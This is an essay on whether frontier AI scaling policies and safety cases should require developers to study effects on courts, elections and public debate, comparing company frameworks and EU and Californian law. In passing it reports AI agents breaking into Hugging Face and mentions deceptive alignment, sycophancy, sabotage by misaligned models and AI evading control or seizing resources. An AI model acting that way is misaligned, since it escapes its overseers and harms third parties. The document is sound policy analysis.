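# Whether AI safety cases and scaling policies should require studies of societal and institutional effects

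## What safety cases and scaling policies cover now

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and since 2023 these companies have published rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to train further or release. The rules deal mainly with a few extreme dangers: biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Some researchers and policymakers want the rules to also require developers to study how their models affect courts, elections, schools, the press and public debate. Others think such studies belong outside these rules, or that someone other than the developer should do them. The existing documents already address these effects in places, under several names, but the provisions vary widely in how binding they are.

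### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines the term similarly and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. British nuclear operators had to justify the safety of their plants to a licensing authority. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, 1992 regulations required offshore operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Under such a regime, the operator bears the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI, saying that a developer should be able to explain why it thinks a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, where "safe enough" means that it poses no unacceptable risk.

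For example, suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot to the public and worries that it could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The *claim* is that offering the chatbot will not significantly raise the chance of an attack with such a pathogen. The *argument* might be that an amateur would need help with certain laboratory steps, that a filter blocks the model's answers about those steps, and that people who try to get around the filter rarely succeed before the company closes their accounts. The *evidence* is whatever supports each part of the argument, such as the filter's test results, a report by outside specialists who spent weeks attacking it, and the response times of the team that closes accounts. The *context* is that users can reach the model only through the company's own servers.

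If the company later publishes the model's weights (its numerical parameters), anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the filter. The claim is then no longer supported, even though the model has not changed. Effects on institutions also depend on context, because they come largely from how many people use a model and for what, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

### Scaling policies

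A scaling policy is a developer's published set of rules linking what its models can do to the safeguards required before further training or release. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It finds that they usually include tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities, a schedule for those tests (typically during training, before deployment and after it), and conditions under which the developer halts. The central element is the capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards.

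Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. That version matched capability levels with sets of safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. GovAI also describes such company frameworks as a foundation for later law, including California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

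A scaling policy sets a standard, and a safety case is one way to show that a model meets it. The link is most explicit in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models. When a model reaches one of the framework's "Critical Capability Levels", Google adds a safety case to its assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. An internal governance body must find that risk acceptable before anyone outside the company gets the model. For low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers, Google may skip assessing the model's capabilities, but the governance body must still find the remaining risk acceptable.

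Anthropic has moved towards arguments by a different route. It had relied on tests specified in advance, but the October 2024 version of its policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the thresholds. According to the policy's public record of changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required a written case about the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The company conceded that ruling the threshold out had become harder and more subjective than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

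Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer fixes lists of controls for future levels of capability. Instead, it states for each threshold what a developer should make a "strong argument" about. Anthropic recommends these standards to the whole industry but declines to commit to them alone. It promises to delay development or deployment as needed when it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained catastrophic risk. Otherwise, its firm commitment is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the model.

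### Societal and institutional effects

Societal effects are changes in how groups, institutions or public discourse work, rather than harm to an identifiable user or victim. Institutional effects are societal effects on institutions such as courts, elections, schools, the press and public administration.

When a ministry opens a draft regulation for public comment, campaigners on every side might use a chatbot to write tens of thousands of letters, each worded differently. Officials could then no longer tell how many people hold a given view, and the consultation would lose much of its use even though nobody had broken a law or suffered an injury. Similarly, a large share of voters in an election might ask the same two or three AI assistants to explain the parties' tax plans, and the assistants might share a slight slant in the facts they mention. Any one answer might be defensible. Any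 effect on public discourse would come from the answers in aggregate, and finding it would require comparing a great many conversations.

Both cases could become instances of accumulative harm, serious harm that builds up from many small effects without a single marking event. Neither fits easily into *harmful manipulation*, the category that EU rules and some company policies use for distorting beliefs or behaviour at scale. The ministry's officials face a volume problem, and nobody set out to deceive them. The assistants' slant may not be part of anyone's strategy either. A policy that covers harmful manipulation can therefore still leave out most societal effects.

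A safety case can discuss "societal risk" at length without covering institutions or public discourse, because in safety engineering the term usually means the risk that one accident kills many people. Engineers express this risk as a curve, plotting the number of deaths against the yearly frequency of accidents at least that deadly. The UK Health and Safety Executive's 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, proposed treating a single accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeded one in 5,000 per year.

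### Three meanings of "require"

A proposal to "require" studies of societal effects can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement depends on which one the speaker means.

A *study duty* is an obligation to investigate an effect. In the ministry's case, the developer would have to find out whether people use its model to flood public consultations and what follows when they do, but it would not have to do anything further with the results. A *disclosure duty* is an obligation to publish the findings or give them to an authority, so that the ministry or a regulator could act on them. A *release condition* forbids the release of a model unless a finding meets a stated standard. Someone must first write that standard, which means deciding how much damage to a consultation process is too much and how sure the developer must be.

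A company can meet one of these obligations without meeting the others. It may study an effect thoroughly and tell no one, or disclose an unfavourable finding and release the model anyway. A person can consistently support the study duty and oppose the release condition, for example because they think the measurements are too uncertain to decide whether a model is released.

The policies already differ in which of these duties they impose, even for catastrophic harm. Anthropic's policy requires it to study risks and disclose them in Risk Reports, but its promises to hold a model back depend on what competitors do. Google's policy sets a condition for release but makes a weaker commitment to disclose. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with governments. Adding societal effects to Anthropic's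 current policy would mostly mean adding a new part to a published report, while adding them to Google's could block a release.

### The companies' present scope

OpenAI has two relevant documents. It introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and issued a second version in April 2025. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

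| Document | Date | Risks with defined thresholds or tiers | Treatment of societal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Outside the policy, unless severe enough to count as catastrophic |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | No category; persuasion dropped |
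| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control | Harmful manipulation listed, without tiers |
| Google: Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | One exploratory threshold, for harmful manipulation |
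| Meta: Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons | No category |

Anthropic states in the introduction to its scaling policy that the policy concentrates on the catastrophic risks the company ranks highest, and that its Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns. The Usage Policy sets rules for customers. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that a revision taking effect in November 2026 clarifies the company's position on deceptive activity and surveillance systems, and requires a human with the authority to change the model's recommendations in high-risk health, legal and financial uses. Some of those rules may well protect institutions, but they govern what a customer may do and don't require Anthropic to study its customers' combined effect on a court system or a profession. The societal impacts research does address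 questions of that kind, but nothing in the scaling policy connects its findings to release decisions.

The boundary is less firm than this division suggests. In a footnote, Anthropic describes catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and says it uses the term in its plain meaning. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so a lasting collapse of credible elections in many countries could reasonably count. The threshold for automated research also mentions rapid disruption of the global balance of power, a political outcome that involves casualties only indirectly. Still, a Risk Report has to cover only the listed threats and the company's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. A reader could use those criteria to ask why institutional breakdown is missing, but the policy does not oblige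 Anthropic to add it.

Each Risk Report must also contain a risk-benefit determination, in which Anthropic explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks it has identified. The identified risks are limited to catastrophic ones, while the benefits are benefits "to the world", with no similar limit. The wording can be read narrowly, so that better medical research would count in favour of a model but gradual damage to the press would not count against it. It can also be read more broadly, so that such damage would count, because the company's stated aim is for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs to the world at large.

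Reviewers' expertise is a practical obstacle to the broader reading. The policy provides for outside review of Risk Reports in certain cases, and Anthropic commits to choosing reviewers with significant experience evaluating dangerous capabilities and propensities. A specialist in courts or electoral administration might not qualify, though the company is allowed to divide a report among several reviewers by subject.

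Among the documents in the table, only Google's defines a threshold at which influence over what people believe triggers a requirement for a safety case before general release. This exploratory threshold, for harmful manipulation, applies to a model that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions with it, so that additional harm on a severe scale can reasonably be expected.

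However, the threshold covers only a model's power over the people who talk to it, and Google places it under misuse, meaning harm caused by threat actors. Letters to a ministry would fall far short of it. An unintended slant common to several assistants would also fall short, unless one model's influence was strong enough on its own. Google adds that research on the subject is at an early stage and that the threshold may change substantially. It recommends only moderate security for such models, reasoning that the harm unfolds more slowly than in other scenarios and that society has defences against it. Google leaves other risks to its general responsibility practices, although it says it is still looking for further areas where severe risks might arise.

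Meta's February 2025 framework has the narrowest list of risks, covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. To be included, a risk must have an outcome that is plausible, catastrophic, impossible to bring about with existing tools, and either immediate or irreparable. Accumulative harm, which builds up over years, can meet the last condition only if it is irreparable. The framework is the oldest in the table, and Meta's current scope may differ.

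### OpenAI's persuasion category

OpenAI once made the release of its models depend partly on their capacity for persuasion. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in beta in December 2023, graded models from low to critical for persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model at the critical level of persuasion could produce content strong enough to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The framework set separate thresholds for deployment and further training, which thezvi specifically approved of in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower in every category with safeguards in place.

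The persuasion category produced results that readers could compare across models. In its August 2024 report on GPT-4o, OpenAI rated persuasion as medium risk, by a narrow margin, and the other three categories as low. OpenAI had measured how strongly model-generated text and speech persuaded participants in experiments, but had not measured any change in public discourse.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Under the revised version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new in kind, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the document that describes how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations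 of influence operations. Most of these measures concern conduct and misuse in deployed products, and none requires OpenAI to reach a finding about persuasion before it releases a model.

OpenAI brought the subject back in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in its Frontier Governance Framework, which defines it as risk from the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes. This definition comes closer to institutional effects than the 2023 category did, but the framework's stated purpose is to meet obligations under Californian and European rules. Unlike the Californian statute, the European code has a manipulation category, so the code is the likelier reason OpenAI brought the subject back.

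The new category is also weaker than the old one. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks in the document, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation. It considers many manipulation risks better suited to post-deployment monitoring, which measures a model's use and effects after release, than to testing before release. Under the framework's general release condition, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. But the 2026 entry for harmful manipulation has no tiers, so a reader cannot tell what result would be unacceptable. In 2023, OpenAI had a published scale by which a model could fail on persuasion, a narrower danger.

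The Preparedness Framework may change again. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after its model Astra had neared a critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met that threshold. The breach and the threshold both concern cybersecurity and control, and neither gives the company a particular reason to restore persuasion to the framework.

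### The legal scope

The EU AI Act places special duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models and can spread at scale through the chain of products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, sets out steps for applying this definition. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta declined but remains subject to the Act.

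Under the code, signatories must always treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to manage among five broad types based on the Act: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include risks to public mental health and democratic processes, and risks from the concentration of power.

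On paper, the broad types of risk give the European code a much wider scope than any company policy, because a signatory must consider effects on society as a whole. But the signatory decides, subject to the regulator's scrutiny, whether an effect it finds counts as a systemic risk. Ordinary institutional effects are hard to fit within the statutory definition, which requires a risk to be *specific to* high-impact capabilities. For example, flooding a consultation with letters doesn't require such capabilities, because a cheap, unremarkable model can write adequate ones. The flooding might do real damage to public administration and still fall outside the code.

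Once a signatory identifies a systemic risk, it takes on all three kinds of obligation. It has a study duty to gather evidence, run evaluations, model how the harm could come about and monitor the model after release. It has a disclosure duty, owed more to an authority than to the public, to report to the European Commission's AI Office. It must also meet a release condition by deciding whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead. For harmful manipulation, these obligations apply without any prior finding by the company. It is up to the AI Office to decide whether OpenAI's exploratory approach satisfies them.

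California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and is much narrower. Its "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

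- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, in either case without meaningful human oversight;
- evasion of the control of its developer or user.

Every element of this definition tends to exclude societal effects. Loss of trust in a court is not an injury or a loss of property, and accumulative harm has no single incident. The definition resembles what engineers call societal risk, meaning many deaths in one accident, and even uses the same number, 50. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report on their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. It does not itself prohibit a release when the assessment is bad.

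These laws have already affected how companies divide their documents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines systemic risk partly by a version of California's thresholds, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That is far lower than the threshold of thousands of deaths in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic addresses statutory definitions in separate compliance documents rather than in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its European duties on harmful manipulation therefore apply whether or not that policy mentions the subject, and the omission doesn't prove that the company does nothing about it.

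### Proposals since September 2026

In the autumn of 2026 developers began to describe safety cases as part of their own practice, which might have been a chance to widen their scope. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for what a developer should document before continuing a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Its three headings are technical safeguards, operational guidelines, and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

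OpenAI's guidelines have no heading for societal effects, largely because of the stage of development they cover. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply to this form of training and exclude internal and external deployment. It lists measures including cleaner training data, stronger isolation of the model, tamper-proof records of what agents do, and live monitoring that can pause a run. An agent in training can break out of its environment and attack another company's computers, as happened in July, but it cannot alter public debate in an election until people are using it or it has escaped.

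OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers deployment. The company says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to the public. At each stage it asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The protections it describes are isolation, monitoring, alignment (training a model to act as people intend) and controls on the surrounding system. They address what a model might do or help someone do. With all of them in place, a model could behave exactly as its users wish and still fill the ministry's post room with letters.

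In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors), and pacing the frontier of AI. None of the five is specifically about institutions or public discourse, but a risk assessment requirement could cover them, depending on how a legislature defined the risks.

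OpenAI's leaders answered with their own proposal, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggest common standards that would require a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass a set level of capability. The main measure would be perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. They also hold that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but the criteria for the first level would concentrate on whether people can monitor what the models do.

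## The case for including societal effects

The developers' proposals of autumn 2026 leave institutions and public debate largely outside the rules. Researchers in philosophy, law, safety engineering and risk studies have given reasons to include them, but few explicitly call for a new duty on AI developers. Most supply a premise, and advocates of a requirement have to argue from that premise to a rule.

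### Harm without a single event

One argument for including societal effects is that they could lead to the kind of catastrophe that scaling policies should address. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity cannot recover. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources for its own goal. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust until a modest shock causes a collapse. She compares this with climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a serious problem.

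In her illustration, set in 2040, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic instability and the loss of rights have been building up for years. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people struggle to tell authentic records from fabricated ones. Then a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

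Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment. She cites research on cascading failures in electrical grids and automated trading, which is evidence that failures can spread through connected systems. Nobody has shown that AI's social harms compound in the same way, and she lists building and validating models of this process as future work.

The scenario is a problem even for a policy limited to catastrophic risks. Most of the company policies cover its trigger, a cyberattack, but not the condition of the society that the attack hits. Suppose a developer estimates the damage on the assumption that banks, hospitals and governments will cope as well as they do today. If AI products have weakened them in the meantime, the estimate will be too low.

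*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could permanently lose control without a triggering event. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI replaces human labour and judgement, these systems need people less, and people have less power to steer them. A strike has little force against a firm that can replace the strikers with machines, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens represented.

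Firms that keep close human oversight lose business to competitors that hand decisions to AI systems, and people stop investing in skills they expect machines to acquire. Companies enriched by automation can then spend money to shape policy and public opinion, which makes political resistance harder. All of this can happen without any AI system seeking power, so tests of individual models for dangerous behaviour could find none.

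The historical premises have good support. Labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for over a century, and research on the growth of modern states links their responsiveness to their need for taxes, workers and soldiers. It is a forecast that AI will replace people across nearly all cognitive work, and an inference that institutions will then drift away from human interests. The inference can't be tested against precedent because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has ever seen these systems run without people.

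Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that the ordinary use of current AI systems damages institutions. The two law professors define an institution as the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine or education, rather than a particular hospital or school. Institutions last because experienced people pass on their judgement, defined roles make somebody answerable, and internal disagreement allows the rules to change. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI systems encourage people to hand over skilled tasks, so expertise declines. They add that the systems automate choices at points where somebody might have objected, and displace the contact between colleagues that sustains a common purpose.

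For example, a court might let an AI system draft its routine rulings. Junior lawyers would no longer learn by writing them, and a doubtful rule that a clerk would once have questioned could be applied in a thousand cases, even if every draft were legally correct. *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with two professors, stresses that the conflict they describe does not depend on misuse.

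An obvious objection is that better design could avoid these effects. Hartzog and Silbey discuss a proposal to keep human lines of accountability clear, let staff verify that a system works, and introduce AI only where it leaves an institution's legitimacy intact. They answer that money and haste weaken such safeguards, and that AI does substantial harm to institutions even in the best deployments. The first claim is plausible. Their conclusion that AI is a "death sentence" for civic institutions depends on the second, which only evidence from well-run deployments could establish. Sympathetic readers also have reservations. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, praises the article's focus but expects even people who dislike AI to disagree with much of it. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admires the article but would limit its claim to generative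 AI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a more damaging criticism of the gradual scenarios. He argues that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. In both, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although past technologies have met with conflict and organised action. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through. People also act on what they believe is coming, much as depositors who believe a rumour can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money. Expecting powerful AI could therefore be enough to cause upheavals that no extrapolation of present trends would predict.

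The criticism is slightly too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that economic power could buy off or outweigh the response. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance, but their resistance only brings more of it. Both works consider opposition, but they assume rather than demonstrate that it mostly fails.

An advocate of societal studies can accept most of Jedlička's criticism. If public reactions can change the outcome, as he believes, the catastrophe is less likely, but finding its early stages becomes more valuable. People can only oppose what they know is happening to them, and a profession cannot organise against a loss of skill that nobody has measured.

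### The system in its setting

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, come to social effects through engineering practice. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced safety case weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness, an integrated one connects social claims to technical ones, and a grounded one keeps to established safety methods. The case has three levels, each supporting the one above:

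1. The ethics argument, at the top, claims that using the AI system is ethically acceptable.
2. The system argument claims that the whole system, including the people and organisations around the model, is safe enough both within its intended operating conditions and outside them.
3. The model argument covers the AI model itself. For a general-purpose model, the evidence comes mainly from capability tests, independent audits and red teaming, in which specialists try to make the model misbehave.

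Work on frontier safety cases has so far concentrated on what models can do, considered apart from any particular use.

The ethics argument includes societal claims at its top level, where a justice module brings together separate modules for benefit, harm, human autonomy and transparency. The justice module's main claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. Its supporting claims include that no group bears risk without any benefit and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities.

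In the ministry's flooded consultation, people who write their own letters gain nothing from the chatbot and lose much of their chance to be heard. Testing the model alone would not reveal this effect, but a developer following the BIG structure would have to count these people among those affected, and then remove the imbalance or justify it.

Habli and colleagues argue that even arguments about weapons contain assumptions about society. A model that can help a novice develop a biological threat does harm only if the novice has hostile intentions and can get the necessary resources. A developer who argues that such an attack is unlikely is already making claims about the world outside the model.

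It is difficult to decide who should write the top level. The worked examples include a robot that helps people dress and a satellite that detects wildfires, each with a known purpose and setting. A general chatbot has too many uses for its developer to list everyone affected, but a court that adopts the chatbot could do this much better for its own users.

Who should write the ethics argument depends on who runs the service. A developer that offers a chatbot directly to the public is also its deployer, and it can at least address the main uses it observes. If the developer instead sells access to a court's software supplier, the supplier and the court are better placed to write the argument, but they will need information from the developer.

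A second weakness concerns safety cases themselves. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. They also report critics' complaint that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, a review highlighted how a safety case can degenerate into paperwork. Broad social claims with no agreed test would be especially easy to support on paper.

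*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which Habli co-wrote, identifies features of established practice that frontier safety cases mostly lack, including evidence from the whole life of a system. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to call a finished model safe because they cannot find problems with it at release. The safety case for an aircraft engine, by contrast, rests on design decisions made throughout development. Tests such as simulated bird strikes are one step among many, and engineers keep revising the case until the engine is taken out of service.

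The other gap is the lack of systematic risk assessment. Engineers begin by identifying hazards, then estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, reduce the risk, and record who accepts the risk that remains, whereas frontier safety cases tend to start from a short list of catastrophes. The paper asks whether a badly specified goal would count as a hazard under such a list only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage or a certain number of deaths, and who decides. A sycophantic model, one that tells users what they want to hear, could amplify bias or cause psychological harm well below either threshold.

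The paper does not call for studies of courts or elections. The top claim in its worked example is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the example's two hazards are weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its true goals. It describes the hazards of traditional safety engineering as physical, environmental and, increasingly, psychological. Critics could object that adding public discourse to that list stretches the concept of a hazard too far. The paper still supports wider studies indirectly, because a developer that had to search for hazards before choosing among them, and to keep gathering evidence after release, would be more likely to notice effects that appear only when millions of people use a model.

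### How companies choose their risks

If developers choose which risks to study, their reasons for choosing them matter. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 Future of Being Human preprint by the risk scholar Andrew Maynard, compares the safety and compliance documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from 2023 to 2026. Maynard rewrote the paper himself from a draft produced with Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the companies he studies. But the documents are dated and public, so others can check his claims against them.

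Maynard calls a risk that no one takes responsibility for in their framework an "orphan risk". He names four filters that determine which risks tend to stay in the documents companies write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost.

OpenAI's 2025 framework includes measurability among its criteria for choosing which risks to track. This favours risks that a company can test for. Google's exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation is a partial exception.

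*Severity* has the strongest support. OpenAI limits its framework to severe harms, and Anthropic and Meta limit theirs to catastrophic ones. OpenAI measures severity in deaths, grave injuries and dollars, and the choice of units matters as much as the threshold. A country could lose its ability to hold credible elections without any countable deaths or agreed dollar cost, and OpenAI's framework would then not count the harm as severe, however grave it was.

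An *auditability* filter favours risks for which outsiders can check what the company has done. None of the companies gives this as a criterion, and it fits OpenAI's record poorly. OpenAI removed its persuasion category even though the published scale and ratings made it fairly easy to audit. The subject became hard to audit after that decision, so poor auditability can hardly explain the removal.

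*Competitive pressure* discourages companies from including risks that would slow them down relative to their rivals, though the evidence for this is circumstantial. A high persuasion rating would have blocked a release, so keeping the category could have put OpenAI at a disadvantage. OpenAI gave other reasons for dropping it, and the documents do not establish its motive. Anthropic openly ties some of its promises to what competitors do. Competition has weakened those promises, but the catastrophic risks they cover remain on Anthropic's list.

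The companies' own wording therefore confirms two of the filters, while the other two remain interpretations. Maynard's idea of a "safety differential", the gap between the risks a company selects and the risks regulators select for it, is better supported. He sees little sign that the danger suddenly grew between when OpenAI removed persuasion and when it returned to the subject in a compliance document, whereas its legal obligations did grow. But regulators filter risks too. California's statute leaves out nearly all institutional effects, so a legal list is not a neutral measure of what a company has missed.

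Maynard's complaint also concerns what happens to the excluded risks, so it holds even if a rule that can stop a release should cover only severe dangers that can be measured. He writes that OpenAI's other measures against persuasion were real but discretionary, with no published thresholds, no responses promised in advance and no public record of how the company's thinking changed. A company could meet much of that complaint by publishing which risks it considered and why it left some out, without making any of them grounds for blocking a model.

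### What the developer knows and controls

The argument from position is that developers can see and act on societal effects in ways that others cannot. The ministry's officials cannot tell which of the letters came from the same chatbot, or from a handful of accounts, but the chatbot's developer can look for the pattern in its own records. A researcher can ask an AI assistant test questions about tax plans, but only the developer knows what voters asked and what they were told across millions of conversations. The developer can also change the model, limit a feature or delay a release, which no court or newspaper can do.

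Safety engineering has long divided labour in a similar way. Regulators set goals and leave developers and operators to work out how to meet them because, as Habli and colleagues explain, fixed technical rules soon fall behind in a fast-moving industry. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from universities, standards bodies and companies including Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, states the principle more generally. It recommends dividing responsibility according to each party's actual control over models and applications, access to information and ability to respond.

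A developer nevertheless sees only part of what happens. It can tell from its records that a user asked for 500 letters, but not whether the user sent them, how officials reacted, or how many more came from a rival's model or from one running on someone's own computer. It also has a commercial interest in what a study finds. Kasirzadeh, whose work supplies much of the argument about severity, does not assign the monitoring of accumulative risks to developers. She recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

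Such bodies would still need evidence about use, and developers hold much of it. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to leave the whole study to the developer, but a weak reason not to require its contribution. The developer's position also gives little reason to withhold models. The World Internet Conference report proposes matching the response to the speed of the harm, with tests and thresholds before deployment for consequences that are widespread and hard to reverse, and sustained monitoring with early adjustment for effects that build up over time. It places AI's effects on employment and education in the second group.

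### Counting costs with benefits

The last argument is that a company has already made a judgement about society when it says a model's benefits justify its risks, as Anthropic does in its risk-benefit determination. If such a calculation can include benefits of any kind, the argument goes, it can also include harms of any kind.

The same use of an AI model often produces both a benefit and a harm. Suppose a developer credits its model with helping a welfare office clear its backlog, but the office did so by issuing decisions that no official could explain to the applicants. Issuing those decisions saved time and reduced accountability. A report that records only the time saved leaves out the harm. The justice module in the BIG argument guards against this by requiring benefits and harms to appear together, along with who receives each.

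Many of the benefits are as uncertain as the social harms, so a developer that counts cures nobody has yet discovered cannot consistently exclude harms for being too uncertain. A better response would be to stop claiming the benefits and argue only that the remaining risk is low, which would remove the inconsistency. Google's framework mostly takes this approach, since it focuses on whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. The argument from consistency therefore has much less force against Google than against Anthropic.

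### What the arguments require of developers

A requirement to study a societal effect is justified only if the potential harm is plausible and serious and someone is able to investigate it. Making a model's release depend on the results needs considerably stronger justification. The standard must also be set in advance, the findings must be available before release, and there must be some reason to think that holding back that particular model would prevent the harm.

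The severity argument justifies studying these effects, but not making a model's release depend on the findings. Kasirzadeh leaves critical thresholds to other work, so nobody can yet say which findings should stop a release. The competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe is also a reason not to bind only one company, because its rivals would continue the process. Binding every developer would solve that problem, but there would still be no standard for stopping a release. If Hartzog and Silbey are right that even the best deployments do damage, it would be better to restrict AI in courts and universities directly, whichever model they use.

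The argument from method comes closest to supporting making these studies a condition of release, because a safety case is meant to justify putting a system into use and is incomplete if a claim is missing. For a system with a defined use, such as a tool for drafting court rulings, the argument could justify barring sales until the developer has shown who gains and who bears the risk. It gives much less reason to withhold a general model because it might influence public debate.

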